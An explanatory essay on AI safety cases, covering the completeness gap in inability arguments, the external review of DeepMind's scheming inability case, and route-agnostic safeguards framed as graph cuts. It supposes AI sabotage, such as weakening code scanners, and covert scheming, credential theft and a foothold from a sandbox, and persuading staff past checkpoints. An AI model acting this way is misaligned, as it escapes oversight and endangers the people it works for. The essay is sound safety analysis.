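# Route-agnostic safeguards as a response to incomplete threat models

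## What does an inability argument claim, and where does it need a complete threat list?

A route-agnostic safeguard prevents or catches harm from an AI system without needing a description in advance of how the harm would happen. For example, a spending cap on an AI agent limits how much money can be lost, whether the cause is a software bug, an outsider's trick or the agent's own plan. Interest in such safeguards comes from a gap in a common argument for releasing AI systems, which is that the system is not capable enough to do serious harm. A developer who argues this way lists the routes to serious harm, where a route is a sequence of steps leading from the AI system to the harm, and tests whether the system could complete them. The tests provide no evidence about any route missing from the list.

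Developers can set out such reasoning in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Carmakers, health services and the high-rise building sector have since adopted them. Older safety regimes mostly prescribed features of a design. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led critics to object that such rules gave developers little reason to assess their systems thoroughly. Under a safety case, reviewers presume the system is unsafe until the developer's argument convinces them. For frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, Buhl and colleagues sketch a target of less than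 one chance in ten million per year of an event that kills a thousand people or more. They concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think safety cases do.

A claim is a statement about the system, its users or its surroundings. Evidence is what directly supports a claim, such as test results or expert opinion, and an argument is the reasoning that leads from evidence to a claim or from one claim to another. A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim or the step that leads to it. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) distinguish three sorts in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. For example, the claim might be that a model cannot find flaws in software, and the evidence might be that it failed a test of this ability. A record of the model finding such a flaw would rebut the claim. A fault in the test equipment would undermine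 the evidence. If the test ran properly but its puzzles bore little resemblance to real software, that would undercut the inference from the evidence to the claim.

Safety cases for AI usually start from threat models, which describe who or what could cause harm, by which steps, and to what target. Feakins and colleagues compare a threat model to what conventional safety engineers call a hazardous event.

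### Four kinds of safety argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer might use into four types, and illustrates them with the example of showing that a robber will not steal a diamond. In an inability argument, the robber cannot steal it under any realistic conditions, perhaps because the robber is an infant who has not learned to walk. In a control argument, the robber might be able to steal it if free, but is in jail. In a trustworthiness argument, the robber could steal it but won't, because of a firm commitment to the law. In a deference argument, the owner hires a security service and relies on its manager's assurance that the diamond is safe. The AI equivalent is relying on the judgement of an AI adviser that has earned credibility.

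Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on these arguments in that order as systems become more capable. Inability comes first because a developer who shows that a system could not cause a catastrophe, even with its weights published and every restriction removed, does not also have to show that safeguards work or that the system would behave well. Clymer and colleagues rate inability arguments as potentially strong but poor at scaling, since a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities.

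### The cyber inability template

The most detailed public model of an inability argument is *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), which concerns cyberattacks and was written by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, then the AI Safety Institute). Few developers had written out their reasoning at this length. But as AISI points out in *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, anyone who cites capability tests to show that a system is safe is already making an inability argument, even if they don't state it.

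The top-level claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues divide this risk into conventional attacks, which resemble known ones, and novel attacks. They then split the conventional attacks into risk models, each a combination of an actor, a "harm vector" (the method of attack) and a target. In their worked example, a technical non-expert uses the AI system to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The claim to establish is that the system does not raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, the next tier of attacker.

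Nobody can safely test that on a real power grid, so the next step is to replace the attack with proxy tasks, which are safer, gradable exercises where performance should track performance in the real attack. Goemans and colleagues choose capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must break into a practice system to retrieve a hidden string of characters. One set tests finding weaknesses and another tests exploiting them. To interpret the scores, evaluators also need to know how well non-experts and apprentices do on the same tasks with only an internet search to help them.

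The last step is to choose the test conditions. The model may work alone, work under human oversight, or assist human volunteers, and evaluators have to draw out as much of its ability as they can with tools, careful prompting and extra training. A score below the apprentice threshold supports the claim that the system cannot do the proxy tasks. This supports the next claim up the tree, that the system gives the non-expert no significant help in attacking infrastructure. Repeating the exercise for each remaining risk model supports the claim about conventional attacks as a whole.

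Each time the argument splits a claim into sub-claims, it needs an assumption that the sub-claims together establish the claim. Goemans and colleagues record this assumption as a side-claim. Barrett and colleagues explain that sub-claims alone do not entail the claim above them, but that the claim follows by modus ponens once a side-claim of the form "if all of these hold, the claim above holds" is added. Several side-claims in the template assert completeness, for instance that the developer has identified every major domain of risk, or every important reason why a test might understate a capability.

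The most important claim here concerns the choice of risk models. Goemans and colleagues suggest supporting it with threat research by authoritative third parties or an outside check of the developer's own analysis. They note a potential defeater, which is that governments may keep some methods of attack secret. As a shortcut, they say developers should test at least the "easiest" risk models, those that demand the least skill, because a system that fails at these is unlikely to succeed at harder ones.

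Dividing attacks into conventional and novel covers every attack by definition, but no one can build a proxy task for an attack that no one has described. The template therefore supports its claim about novel attacks with plans for monitoring, revising the safety case, and taking the system offline in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues note that harm could happen faster than monitoring can catch it, and that commercial pressure weighs against a shutdown. Feakins and colleagues object that this branch attaches evidence directly to a claim, with no argument connecting the two.

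Barrett and colleagues sketch such an argument with invented details. In their sketch, the developer would detect a novel attack and take the system offline within seven days, and no past novel attack caused more than $1 billion of loss in the seven days after its detection. The doubtful step is the inference from past attacks to AI-assisted ones. This branch is also no longer an inability argument, because the attack may still happen and the argument relies on someone catching it.

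### The argument in logical form

Without its cyber details, an inability argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Every route on the list requires at least one capability from a stated set.
2. The system lacks every capability in that set.
3. The list includes every route that carries significant risk.
4. Therefore the system will not cause serious harm by any route that carries significant risk.

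The third premise is the completeness premise. Premises 1 and 2 alone imply only that the system will not cause serious harm by a listed route, and the completeness premise extends this conclusion to any route. An inability case that Google DeepMind published for Gemini 2.5 Pro depends on a similar premise. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) tested that premise by looking for routes that need neither of the two capabilities named in the case.

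A toy case shows how the argument fails. Suppose a water company gives an AI assistant access to its office computers, and the harm to avoid is a shutdown of the pumps. The developer lists the first three routes below and tests for the capability each one needs, but nobody thinks of the fourth.

| Route to a pump shutdown | Capability it needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the pump controller through an undiscovered software flaw | Finding new flaws | System fails the test |
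| Write malware that spreads from the office network to the pumps | Writing such malware | System fails the test |
| Talk an engineer into revealing a password | Sustained, targeted deception | System fails the test |
| Use a password left in a shared maintenance file and send a routine shutdown command | Reading files and issuing commands | No test; the assistant does both every day |

Premises 1 and 2 are true in this example, and the tests may be as good as tests can be. The conclusion is still false. Total risk is at most the sum of two terms:

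P(serious harm) ≤ P(harm by a listed route) + P(harm by an unlisted route)

Capability tests reduce uncertainty about the first term, but they reduce uncertainty about the second only if the unlisted routes happen to need a capability that someone has tested.

The "easiest risk models" shortcut relies on that exception. A developer need not name every route if each unnamed route requires at least as much of some tested capability as a named one does. This is a reasonable assumption for attacks that differ mainly in the skill they require. It fails in the toy case because the routes do not lie on a single scale of difficulty. The fourth is easier than the other three, and it depends on a carelessly handled password file, which a test of the model alone would never reveal.

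Clymer and colleagues also soften the completeness premise. They ask only that the developer's red team, which searches for harmful strategies, be "sufficiently competitive" with users and with the AI system itself at finding them, and they accept that red teams will always miss some. This relative standard makes sense for human misuse, since a route that no attacker would discover does little damage. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, likewise think a developer might be able to justify the premise for misuse, though this would be difficult if the attacker is a state. They are much less hopeful about cases where the AI system acts on its own, because it may notice routes that humans overlook.

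Companies tend not to commit to a complete threat list. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's commitment to make a compelling case that it has "mapped the most likely and consequential threat models". A company probably can't honestly promise more than that, but the commitment leaves out any route that looked unlikely or that nobody thought of.

Doubt about whether the list is complete also limits confidence in the whole argument. Barrett and colleagues calculated that when part of an argument has seven independent components that must all hold, 95% confidence in its top claim requires about 99.3% confidence in each component, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. They warn against reading much into the absolute values of such figures. Still, a reviewer who is 90% sure that the list is complete can be at most 90% sure that the argument is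 sound, however good the tests are.

### Weak tests and missing routes

Inability arguments can fail in two quite different ways, and the remedies have little in common.

Premise 2 is false if tests understate what a system can do. Evaluators may have prompted the model badly or given it poor tools, or the model may have deliberately underperformed (sandbagging). *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a capability but not an upper one. A model that fails a task might have succeeded with a more skilled evaluator. Goemans and colleagues recommend harder elicitation, fine-tuning on worked solutions, independent review and cautious thresholds, all of which improve tests of capabilities that evaluators have already decided to test.

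Premise 2 can also stop being true as newer models arrive. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger defences than AISI's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards switched off, two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in every attempt. A developer can no longer claim that the two newer models are unable to break into networks, and has to argue from safeguards or from the models' conduct instead.

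A route missing from the threat list is a different problem, because the argument can then fail even if the tests are flawless. Barnett and Thiergart list comprehensive threat modelling and adequate elicitation as separate assumptions, each needing its own justification. They also list the validity of proxy tasks, which can fail for much the same reason as a threat list. If there is an unanticipated way to do the dangerous task, a model's failure at the proxy is little evidence that it can't do the task itself.

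It is less clear how often unforeseen routes matter in practice. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency added that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new, so a competent list of known weaknesses would have covered them. But this evidence concerns human attackers with AI tools, the setting in which Barnett and Thiergart already thought a complete list most attainable. We can infer little from it about an AI system that acts on its own inside a company's network, as in the toy case.

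Goemans and colleagues call uncertainty about whether an analysis is complete "perhaps the core challenge" for frontier AI safety cases. More threat modelling adds threats to the list but doesn't show that the list is complete, so people look for safeguards that would work even against a route to harm that nobody foresaw. The main candidates are limits on permissions and resources, anomaly detection (flagging behaviour that doesn't fit a description of normal behaviour), monitoring for harmful outcomes or their early signs, and AI control, which aims to prevent serious harm even if the AI system is trying to cause it.

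## How do threat lists turn out to be incomplete?

The best-documented example of an incomplete threat list comes from Google DeepMind. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), the company's Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Their argument covers internal deployment, where the company's own staff use the model. Outside reviewers later spent three months looking for gaps in the argument.

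### Two capabilities that every route was supposed to need

Phuong and colleagues did not try to list every route to harm. They proposed that a misaligned model, meaning one with unintended goals, needs two capabilities to do severe damage. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model, defines them. Situational awareness is the ability to work out and use relevant details of the deployment setting, and stealth is the ability to get around basic oversight. The argument runs as follows:

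1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. Therefore it cannot cause severe harm, even if it is misaligned.

If the first step is right, the argument also covers routes that nobody has named, since the model would fail at those too. But the first step is a completeness premise in another form, because it is false if even one route to severe harm requires neither capability.

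DeepMind's threat modelling covered three dangers: sabotage of code, research and decisions. DeepMind set a high bar for stealth by comparing AI systems with employees. Oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company, so an AI system under similar oversight would need similar skill to do the same.

DeepMind then tested the two capabilities separately. In one of five stealth challenges, the model handles customer support tickets and can resolve more of them by cheating, if an overseer doesn't catch it. Many of the eleven awareness challenges require the model to notice that a configuration file is limiting what it can do. For example, it may have to switch off a swear-word filter to write an angry email.

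*Gemini 2.5* reports that the model never succeeded at eight of the eleven awareness challenges in 50 trials. Its best result on the other three was 42%, on a task where it had to give itself access to more tools. It did better at stealth, where success rates were low on three challenges but reached about 44% on Decision Sabotage and about 35% on Oversight Pattern, which is similar to human performance. The argument only requires the model to lack one of the two capabilities, and Google relied mainly on the poor awareness results when it described the risk of severe harm as low.

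Google has kept the theory for later models. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) repeats that severe harm through the three kinds of sabotage requires both awareness and stealth. Gemini 3 Pro solved three of eleven awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges.

### Routes that need neither capability

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, dated April 2026, describes a review by six people who each worked about a day a week, roughly four person-months in total. Throughout, they aimed to show that the system was not safe to deploy. They used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and challenging safety cases. Under this method, an argument succeeds only if no credible doubt remains that could change its conclusion. Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and noted any doubts. The team then checked the logic step by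 step, drew up a model of the deployed system, brainstormed routes to harm and worked out four of them in detail. They also weighed the test evidence and wrote counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case has not justified its conclusion.

The routes the reviewers found fall into two classes. On a precursor route, today's model does no visible damage but weakens the defences that a later model will face. For example, if engineers use Gemini to help maintain tools that scan code for flaws, a misaligned model could add a search pattern that skips certain files, or lower the pass mark in a safety test. Months later, a more capable successor would face weaker checks. The reviewers think deliberate sabotage of this kind probably requires situational awareness. They do not think it generally requires stealth, because people cannot reliably check the volume of code that AI systems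 produce.

Another precursor route involves no misalignment. Staff hand more and more safety work to a model that has performed well so far, and they check its work less and less. Eventually nobody understands the systems well enough to notice when something has gone wrong. The model only has to be able to act autonomously, an ability developers are deliberately building.

On a harm-materialisation route, the model causes the harm directly. It might act on its own initiative, combining file reads and configuration changes that each look innocent, or an employee's mistake might put it in a position to do damage. In one scenario, a safety researcher tests an agent in a sandbox (a computing environment supposed to be sealed off) but leaves it with a privileged account and unrestricted internet access. The agent copies out credentials and sets up a lasting foothold outside the company. This requires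 hacking skill and long-range planning. Stealth and situational awareness would help, but the researcher's mistake has already given the agent access it would otherwise have had to gain itself.

In a second scenario, a coding assistant changes how a cloud service routes its traffic. The change passes the automated checks and a colleague approves it, but under ordinary load it brings down the systems of payment processors, airlines and hospitals. The assistant needs only the ability to write and modify code.

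The reviewers judged scenarios of this sort moderately plausible unless the company adds further defences. This was an informed opinion about imagined events, so they also looked for a real case of severe harm without stealth. DeepMind had not said how much harm counts as severe, so the reviewers set their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

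The reviewers' main example is the outage of 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems worldwide. They put the losses at $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone, but the news article they cite has "up to £2.3bn" in its title, so the figure is better read as an upper estimate than as a minimum. Nobody at CrowdStrike was hiding anything. The update went out through a privileged channel, and the ordinary checks on that channel failed. The reviewers also cite the 2012 trading error at Knight Capital, although its loss of about $460 million falls below their own threshold.

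The CrowdStrike outage is good evidence against DeepMind's claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. If a careless change can get through, a deliberate change that looks careless presumably can too, and making one doesn't take exceptional stealth. The outage is weaker evidence against the claim about scheming, because a failure on that scale is obvious at once, and a model that caused one on purpose would probably soon lose its access. Much also depends on how severe harm is defined. In another 2025 DeepMind paper, which the reviewers quote, Shah and colleagues reserve the term for incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity", and a very expensive software failure might not qualify.

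Some of the disagreement comes from DeepMind's wording. In the diagram of the safety case, DeepMind's top-level claim is that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned. In the text, DeepMind mostly makes the narrower claim that the model could not do so by scheming. An accident with a badly configured sandbox is outside the scope of the narrower claim, so it does not refute it. But the accident is still just as likely, and DeepMind needs another argument to cover it. The reviewers doubt that such an argument exists for every combination of risks, such as a person misusing a scheming model.

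DeepMind also defined the system narrowly. The reviewers divide a deployed AI system into eleven components, including the people who set tasks and approve results, the software that assembles prompts, the memory store, the gateway to outside tools and the safety monitors. DeepMind's tests cover only one of these, the language model. The other components can make up for the model's weaknesses. For example, a model that is poor at working out where it is running doesn't need that skill if its prompt contains the details or it can read notes from earlier sessions.

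### How strongly the tests support the case

The reviewers also weighed the test results by considering, for each claim, whether the results would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They rated the support in words, on a five-step scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation, because they thought numbers would be too subjective.

| Claim in the safety case | Support from the evidence |
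|---|---|
| The stealth challenges reflect the stealth that real scheming would require | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro does worse than humans on these challenges | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
| A model that fails the awareness challenges lacks basic situational awareness | Weak |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro fails the awareness challenges | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weak |

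The tests are poor evidence of what the model could do when deployed. Nine of the eleven awareness challenges are variations on one idea, that the model must realise it has to edit a configuration file, and the reviewers count about three distinct tests in the whole set. A model that is well aware of its situation could also fail them because it gives up too early or uses tools clumsily. Only two of the stealth challenges provide much support for DeepMind's case. One requires the model to cover its tracks, and the other requires it to get prohibited content past an automated filter.

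DeepMind had raised many of these doubts itself. Phuong and colleagues acknowledged that a model might have some other superhuman skill, such as writing code too complex for humans to check, and could then do harm without much stealth. It might also act too fast for human overseers or have more opportunities than any employee. A company might watch its AI systems less closely than its staff, since close oversight costs money. Phuong and colleagues also conceded that the test challenges might be too hard or too specific, that the human comparison data were sparse and noisy, and that low scores might reflect poor elicitation or sandbagging. They still expected the case to hold for immediate successors within four months. The reviewers object that DeepMind neither estimated the risk from these caveats nor explained why it was acceptable.

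DeepMind clarified its top-level claim before the review began and had the chance to comment on a draft, but the published review contains no reply from the company. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide whether to deploy the model or meant it only as research. If it was only research, some of the reviewers' demands are too strict. Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro describes this line of work as exploratory and sets no explicit risk-acceptance criteria for it.

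### What companies promise about unlisted threats

DeepMind's case is unusual mainly because the company published enough detail for outsiders to find the gaps. Most companies describe their reasoning only in a frontier safety framework, a public policy on how they will manage severe risks. Collman, Rogero and Brewer (2025) examined the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of human extinction from advanced AI. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, they argue that these frameworks deal with the threats a company can describe and largely ignore the rest.

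Collman and colleagues compare AI development to crossing a minefield. A sensible walker avoids the mines that a detector picks up, tries to improve the detector, and takes precautions against mines it cannot find. They think most frameworks attempt the first and a few attempt the second, but the third is largely absent. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI did promise to keep searching for unknown categories of catastrophic risk "as they emerge". Collman and colleagues reply that a company needs protection before a risk emerges, and that studying it afterwards may be too late.

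Their most interesting objection is that for some harms there may be no single capability that every route requires. A model might help to engineer a pathogen because it has deep practical knowledge of biology, because it can quickly learn any skill it needs, or because it is very good at planning and delegating the work. If any one of these would be enough, showing that a model lacks the biological knowledge doesn't show that it couldn't help. A developer would have to rule out all three capabilities, along with any others that nobody has listed.

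Google's current wording fits their description fairly well. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says that the company sets capability thresholds by analysing the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm and finding the minimal set of capabilities those paths require. Google treats a model that reaches none of the thresholds as an acceptable risk because the model should lack the capabilities to contribute substantially to severe harm. This is an inability argument, and its completeness premise covers only foreseeable paths.

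Google says that it keeps looking for other areas of severe risk and learns from incidents after release. Its report on Gemini 3 Pro also describes a safety margin that allows for the limits of its threat modelling. Such a margin helps when an unforeseen route needs slightly less of a capability that Google already measures, but not when the route needs a different capability or depends on an employee's mistake.

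Anthropic's March 2025 policy committed it to mapping the most likely and most consequential threats, and to arguing convincingly that no threat model it had left unexamined carried substantial risk. In other words, it promised to argue for the completeness premise. Collman and colleagues point to a counter-example in the same policy. Anthropic acknowledged there that highly persuasive AI might be dangerous, but left it out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the capability well enough. They point out that poor understanding of a risk is not evidence that the risk is small. Anthropic could have met this objection by arguing that the danger from persuasion was low, but it did not give that reason.

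Anthropic replaced this policy in February 2026 with what it calls a comprehensive rewrite. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires Anthropic to publish Risk Reports that assess the overall level of risk from its models. In principle, an overall assessment should include threats nobody has listed, which brings it closer to what Collman and colleagues wanted. But the policy still organises its thresholds around named dangers, such as chemical and biological weapons, and for novel weapons Anthropic plans protections that cover "the most likely vectors".

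For misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, though, the policy recommends that developers make a strong case that one outcome will not happen: their systems carrying out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects early versions of this case to rely heavily on models' limited capabilities. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, it expects developers to add access restrictions, code review, monitoring, and evidence about how the models tend to behave.

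*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a broader comparison first published in December 2025, supports Collman and colleagues on the search for unknown risks. It scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. On identifying unknown risks, every company scored between 0% and 10%, where 0% means the framework never mentions the matter and 10% means it barely acknowledges it. Amazon and G42 indicate that red-teaming might turn up novel risks, and NVIDIA says it may test for "emerging risks", but no company describes a process meant to discover them. Some companies scored much higher on covering known risks, with OpenAI at 63% and Google DeepMind at 43%.

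These scores cover only written commitments, and a company may do more than it promises. For example, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming in a 2022 paper, but the assessors considered only what each framework contained. They also scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, so the results don't cover the 2026 rewrite. Even so, a regulator or customer who reads the frameworks will find almost no commitment to look for threats beyond the list.

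### Can anyone estimate how many routes are missing?

Collman and colleagues want developers to put a number on the total risk, including the risk from threats that nobody has identified, even if the number is partly a guess. One possible starting point is capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate how many animals they cannot see. For example, they catch some fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. If half the marked fish turn up in a second catch, that catch probably contains about half of all the fish in the lake. The method can be applied to hazards if two teams search for them separately.

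Suppose one team lists 20 routes to serious harm and a second team lists 15, with 10 routes on both lists. The second team found 10 of the first team's 20 routes, or half. If it was equally good at finding the routes that the first team missed, its 15 routes are about half of the total:

estimated total = (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

Together the teams have listed 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different routes, so the estimate implies that five remain unseen. Even if all the assumptions hold, the estimate is rough because so few routes are on both lists. Its standard error is about 3.4, so the true total could plausibly be anywhere from 25 to about 36.

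A larger problem is that some routes are harder to think of than others. The calculation assumes that the second team's chance of finding a route doesn't depend on whether the first team found it. In practice both teams tend to find the obvious routes and miss the obscure ones, so their lists overlap more than they otherwise would, which makes the search look more thorough than it was.

A system might have 60 routes, 20 easy to think of and 40 hard. Each team has an 80% chance of finding each easy route and a 10% chance of finding each hard one. On average, each team will list 20 routes (16 easy and 4 hard), and about 13.2 will appear on both lists. The formula then gives 20 × 20 / 13.2, or about 30 routes in total. The teams have found about 27 between them, so the formula implies that only three or four are missing, when about 33 are.

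The size of the error follows from the formula. Let p and q be the two teams' chances of finding a given route, averaged over all N routes. Then, approximately:

estimated total ≈ N × (mean of p × mean of q) / (mean of p × mean of q + covariance of p and q)

If the routes that are hard for one team to find are also hard for the other, the covariance is positive and the estimate is below N. In the extreme case, neither team can think of certain routes, and their figures would be the same whether there were 300 such routes or none.

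AI developers have good reason to expect this kind of error. Most of the companies in the framework assessment track the same two to four areas of risk, and their staff read much the same research. The reviewers of DeepMind's case recommend that people work alone before they discuss their findings, which makes the searches more independent, but people who work alone can still share a blind spot. The formula can also overestimate the total. If one team consists of network engineers and the other of psychologists, they may find few of the same routes because they are looking in different places.

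Applying the method to the lists from DeepMind and its reviewers would produce numbers of little value. DeepMind described three kinds of sabotage and the reviewers worked out four broad routes, at different levels of detail, so it is unclear which items should count as the same. The reviewers had also read DeepMind's list before writing their own and were deliberately looking for what it left out.

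In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) had experts run two standard kinds of hazard workshop on the same clinic, which managed patients taking blood thinners. In one kind, participants answer structured "what if" questions, and in the other they go through each step of a process and consider how it could fail. The first produced 61 risks and the second 72, and fewer than half of the risks on either list appeared on the other. The lists also had little overlap with the risks the clinic already knew about from staff interviews and investigations of past incidents.

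The lists can therefore have shared at most 30 risks. With that overlap, the capture-recapture formula gives a total of about 146 risks, of which the workshops together would have found 103. At least 40 or so would have been missed by both, and more if some risks were harder to think of than others. The exact number is not very reliable, because it depends on when two differently worded risks count as the same one. But either workshop alone would have missed more than half of what the other found, and a clinic is a far more familiar system than a frontier AI model.

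A low overlap like this is a useful warning that both lists are incomplete. A high overlap is much less informative, because the teams might have found nearly everything or might think alike. The number of missing routes also doesn't determine how much risk they pose. Five unlisted routes might all be trivial, or one of them might be more dangerous than the other 25 combined. Nuclear safety analysts treat this risk as part of completeness uncertainty.

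## What makes a safeguard independent of the route to harm?

The water company in the toy case could have protected its pumps without completing its list of routes. Every command from the office network to the pump controller travels over one link, so a check on that link would apply to all four routes, including the unlisted one that used the found password.

### Routes as paths through a graph

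Independence from the route can be defined precisely with a graph. Each point is a situation the AI system could bring about, such as holding a password, and each arrow is a step from one situation to another. One point is the system's starting situation and another is the harm. A route is an unbroken path of arrows from the start to the harm. A safeguard is route-agnostic for that harm if every route crosses at least one of its checkpoints. A set of checkpoints with this property is called a cut.

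A developer can prove that a set of checkpoints is a cut without listing any paths. The developer first draws a boundary with the AI system inside and the harm outside. Any path from the system to the harm must cross this boundary, so if every arrow leading out across it has a checkpoint, every path meets one. The proof doesn't depend on arrows wholly inside or wholly outside the boundary, so the developer doesn't need to know about them.

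Suppose a company's AI agent tries to shut down a hospital's computers. It would have to choose a weakness to exploit, obtain a tool, cover its tracks and deliver the attack. With five options at each of these four stages, there are 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 routes. With six, there are 1,296, so a developer who had examined only the first 625 would have missed 671. But if the agent can affect the outside world only by sending data through the network gateway or by paying someone from the company's payment account, the developer has two places to check, however many routes there are. Places that many routes must pass through are called chokepoints.

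The safety argument now runs as follows:

1. Every path from the system to the harm crosses a checkpoint.
2. Each checkpoint stops anything that would lead to the harm.
3. Therefore the system will not cause that harm.

The completeness premise has changed from "we listed every path" to "every path crosses a checkpoint". This is still a claim about all routes, and it can still be false. But a developer can support it by inspecting a boundary, which is easier than imagining every possible attack. Engineers built the company's network and can count its connections. The remaining risk again has two parts:

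P(harm) ≤ P(a route avoids every checkpoint) + P(a route gets past a checkpoint it crosses)

Both checkpoints in the example have to work, because an agent blocked at the gateway can still try the payment account. If each check misses one attempt in a hundred, independently of the other, an agent that tries both has about a 2% chance of success. Two checkpoints in the same cut therefore don't back each other up. Engineers express this with fault trees, diagrams of how component failures combine to cause an accident, but they use "cut" differently. As *Trust a Few* (2026) explains, a "path set" in a fault tree is a set of components that prevents the accident if they all work, and a "cut set" is a set of failures that together cause it. The gateway and the payment account therefore form a path set, and the failure of either one is a cut set.

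### Checkpoints chosen from a list of routes

A developer might instead start from the known routes and choose checkpoints so that each route crosses at least one. *Trust a Few* classes this as a hitting-set problem, which involves picking at least one element from every set in a collection. The solution may need few checkpoints, but it only covers the known routes.

*Methods for Path Set Attribute Calculation in Network Systems* (2026) gives a small example of how blocking every listed path can fail. Three listed paths lead from point A to point G in a network. Removing the links from B to D and from F to G breaks all three, but anyone can still get from A to G through C, D and E, because that path was not on the list.

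Automated checking doesn't remove the problem. *Goal-Oriented Reduction of Automata Networks* (2016) describes how a computer can verify that disabling certain states makes a goal unreachable. But if the model of the network lacks even one minimal path to the goal, the computer may approve a set of states that leaves that path open. A result in *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) has a similar limit. It shows that in a security game called Cut-The-Rope, the defender's best strategy is to guard the smallest cut between the attacker's starting point and the target, but the proof takes the set of attack paths as given. A developer who derives checkpoints from a threat list still relies on that list, even if the checkpoints look like a general safeguard.

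The argument about the hospital also fails if the agent can persuade a user to act. The agent might tell an employee that the hospital needs an urgent software update, and the employee might carry the file there on a memory stick. No data passes through the gateway and no money leaves the account. When listing the ways the agent could affect the outside world, the developer left out the people who read its messages.

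This route is plausible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) reports that in experiments, AI-generated content can be as effective as human writing at changing people's beliefs. It also says that real-world use of AI for manipulation is documented but not yet widespread. Getting someone to install a file takes more than changing a belief, but human fraudsters regularly do this.

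The developer could cover the missed routes by moving the boundary inwards until it surrounds only the model. A model affects the world through its outputs, so unless someone steals the model, a single checkpoint on the outputs covers every route, including persuasion. But this checkpoint would have to pick out one harmful message among thousands of ordinary ones.

Checking can be easier closer to the target. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* includes a proof that a defender who spot-checks a single attack path should check as close to the target as possible. In the example, a hospital rule against installing unapproved software would stop the memory stick, whoever had sent it. But the rule protects only that hospital, and the AI developer can't control whether the hospital enforces it.

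### What the developer still has to know

A cut separates the system from a particular harm, so someone has to specify which harms matter. Checks on the gateway and the payment account don't stop the agent from deleting the company's own records. They would also miss the precursor route that DeepMind's outside reviewers described, in which a model weakens a code scanner and a later model benefits, because the sabotage happens entirely inside the company and the later model may have different exits.

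A list of harms is usually much shorter than a list of the routes to them, because many routes lead to the same harm. A broad description such as "a loss of more than $1 million" also covers many cases. But if a serious harm is missing from the list, the developer may have no safeguard against it.

The developer also needs a correct map of the exits. The argument still holds if the map omits an arrow inside the boundary, but if it omits even one that crosses the boundary, the checkpoints do not form a cut. The map can also go out of date, for example if someone connects the agent to a new service, or if employees start routinely pasting its code into a system that nobody regarded as connected to it.

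Even if designers have identified the right harms and have a correct map, each check must work on kinds of traffic they did not expect. In the reviewers' cloud scenario, the faulty change went through two checkpoints, and neither stopped it.

### Closing a channel or sorting its traffic

Closing a channel requires no description of harm. If the agent has no payment account, it can't pay a criminal or a legitimate supplier, and nobody has to tell the two payments apart. If the channel stays open, the check has to sort good traffic from bad, and for that it needs some description of one or the other. The water company could put several kinds of check on its link to the pumps:

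| Check on the link | What someone must specify | Shutdown command sent with the found password |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the link | Nothing about the traffic | Stopped |
| Let sensor readings out but no commands in | The permitted direction and type of data | Stopped |
| Block known malware | What harmful programs look like | Gets through |
| Block unusual commands | What normal commands look like | Gets through, because shutdowns are routine |

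All four checks are at the same chokepoint, but only the two that block all commands stop the route that nobody foresaw. The malware filter lets the command through because it contains no malware, and the filter for unusual commands lets it through because the command is ordinary. Blocking all commands also prevents engineers from operating the pumps from the office.

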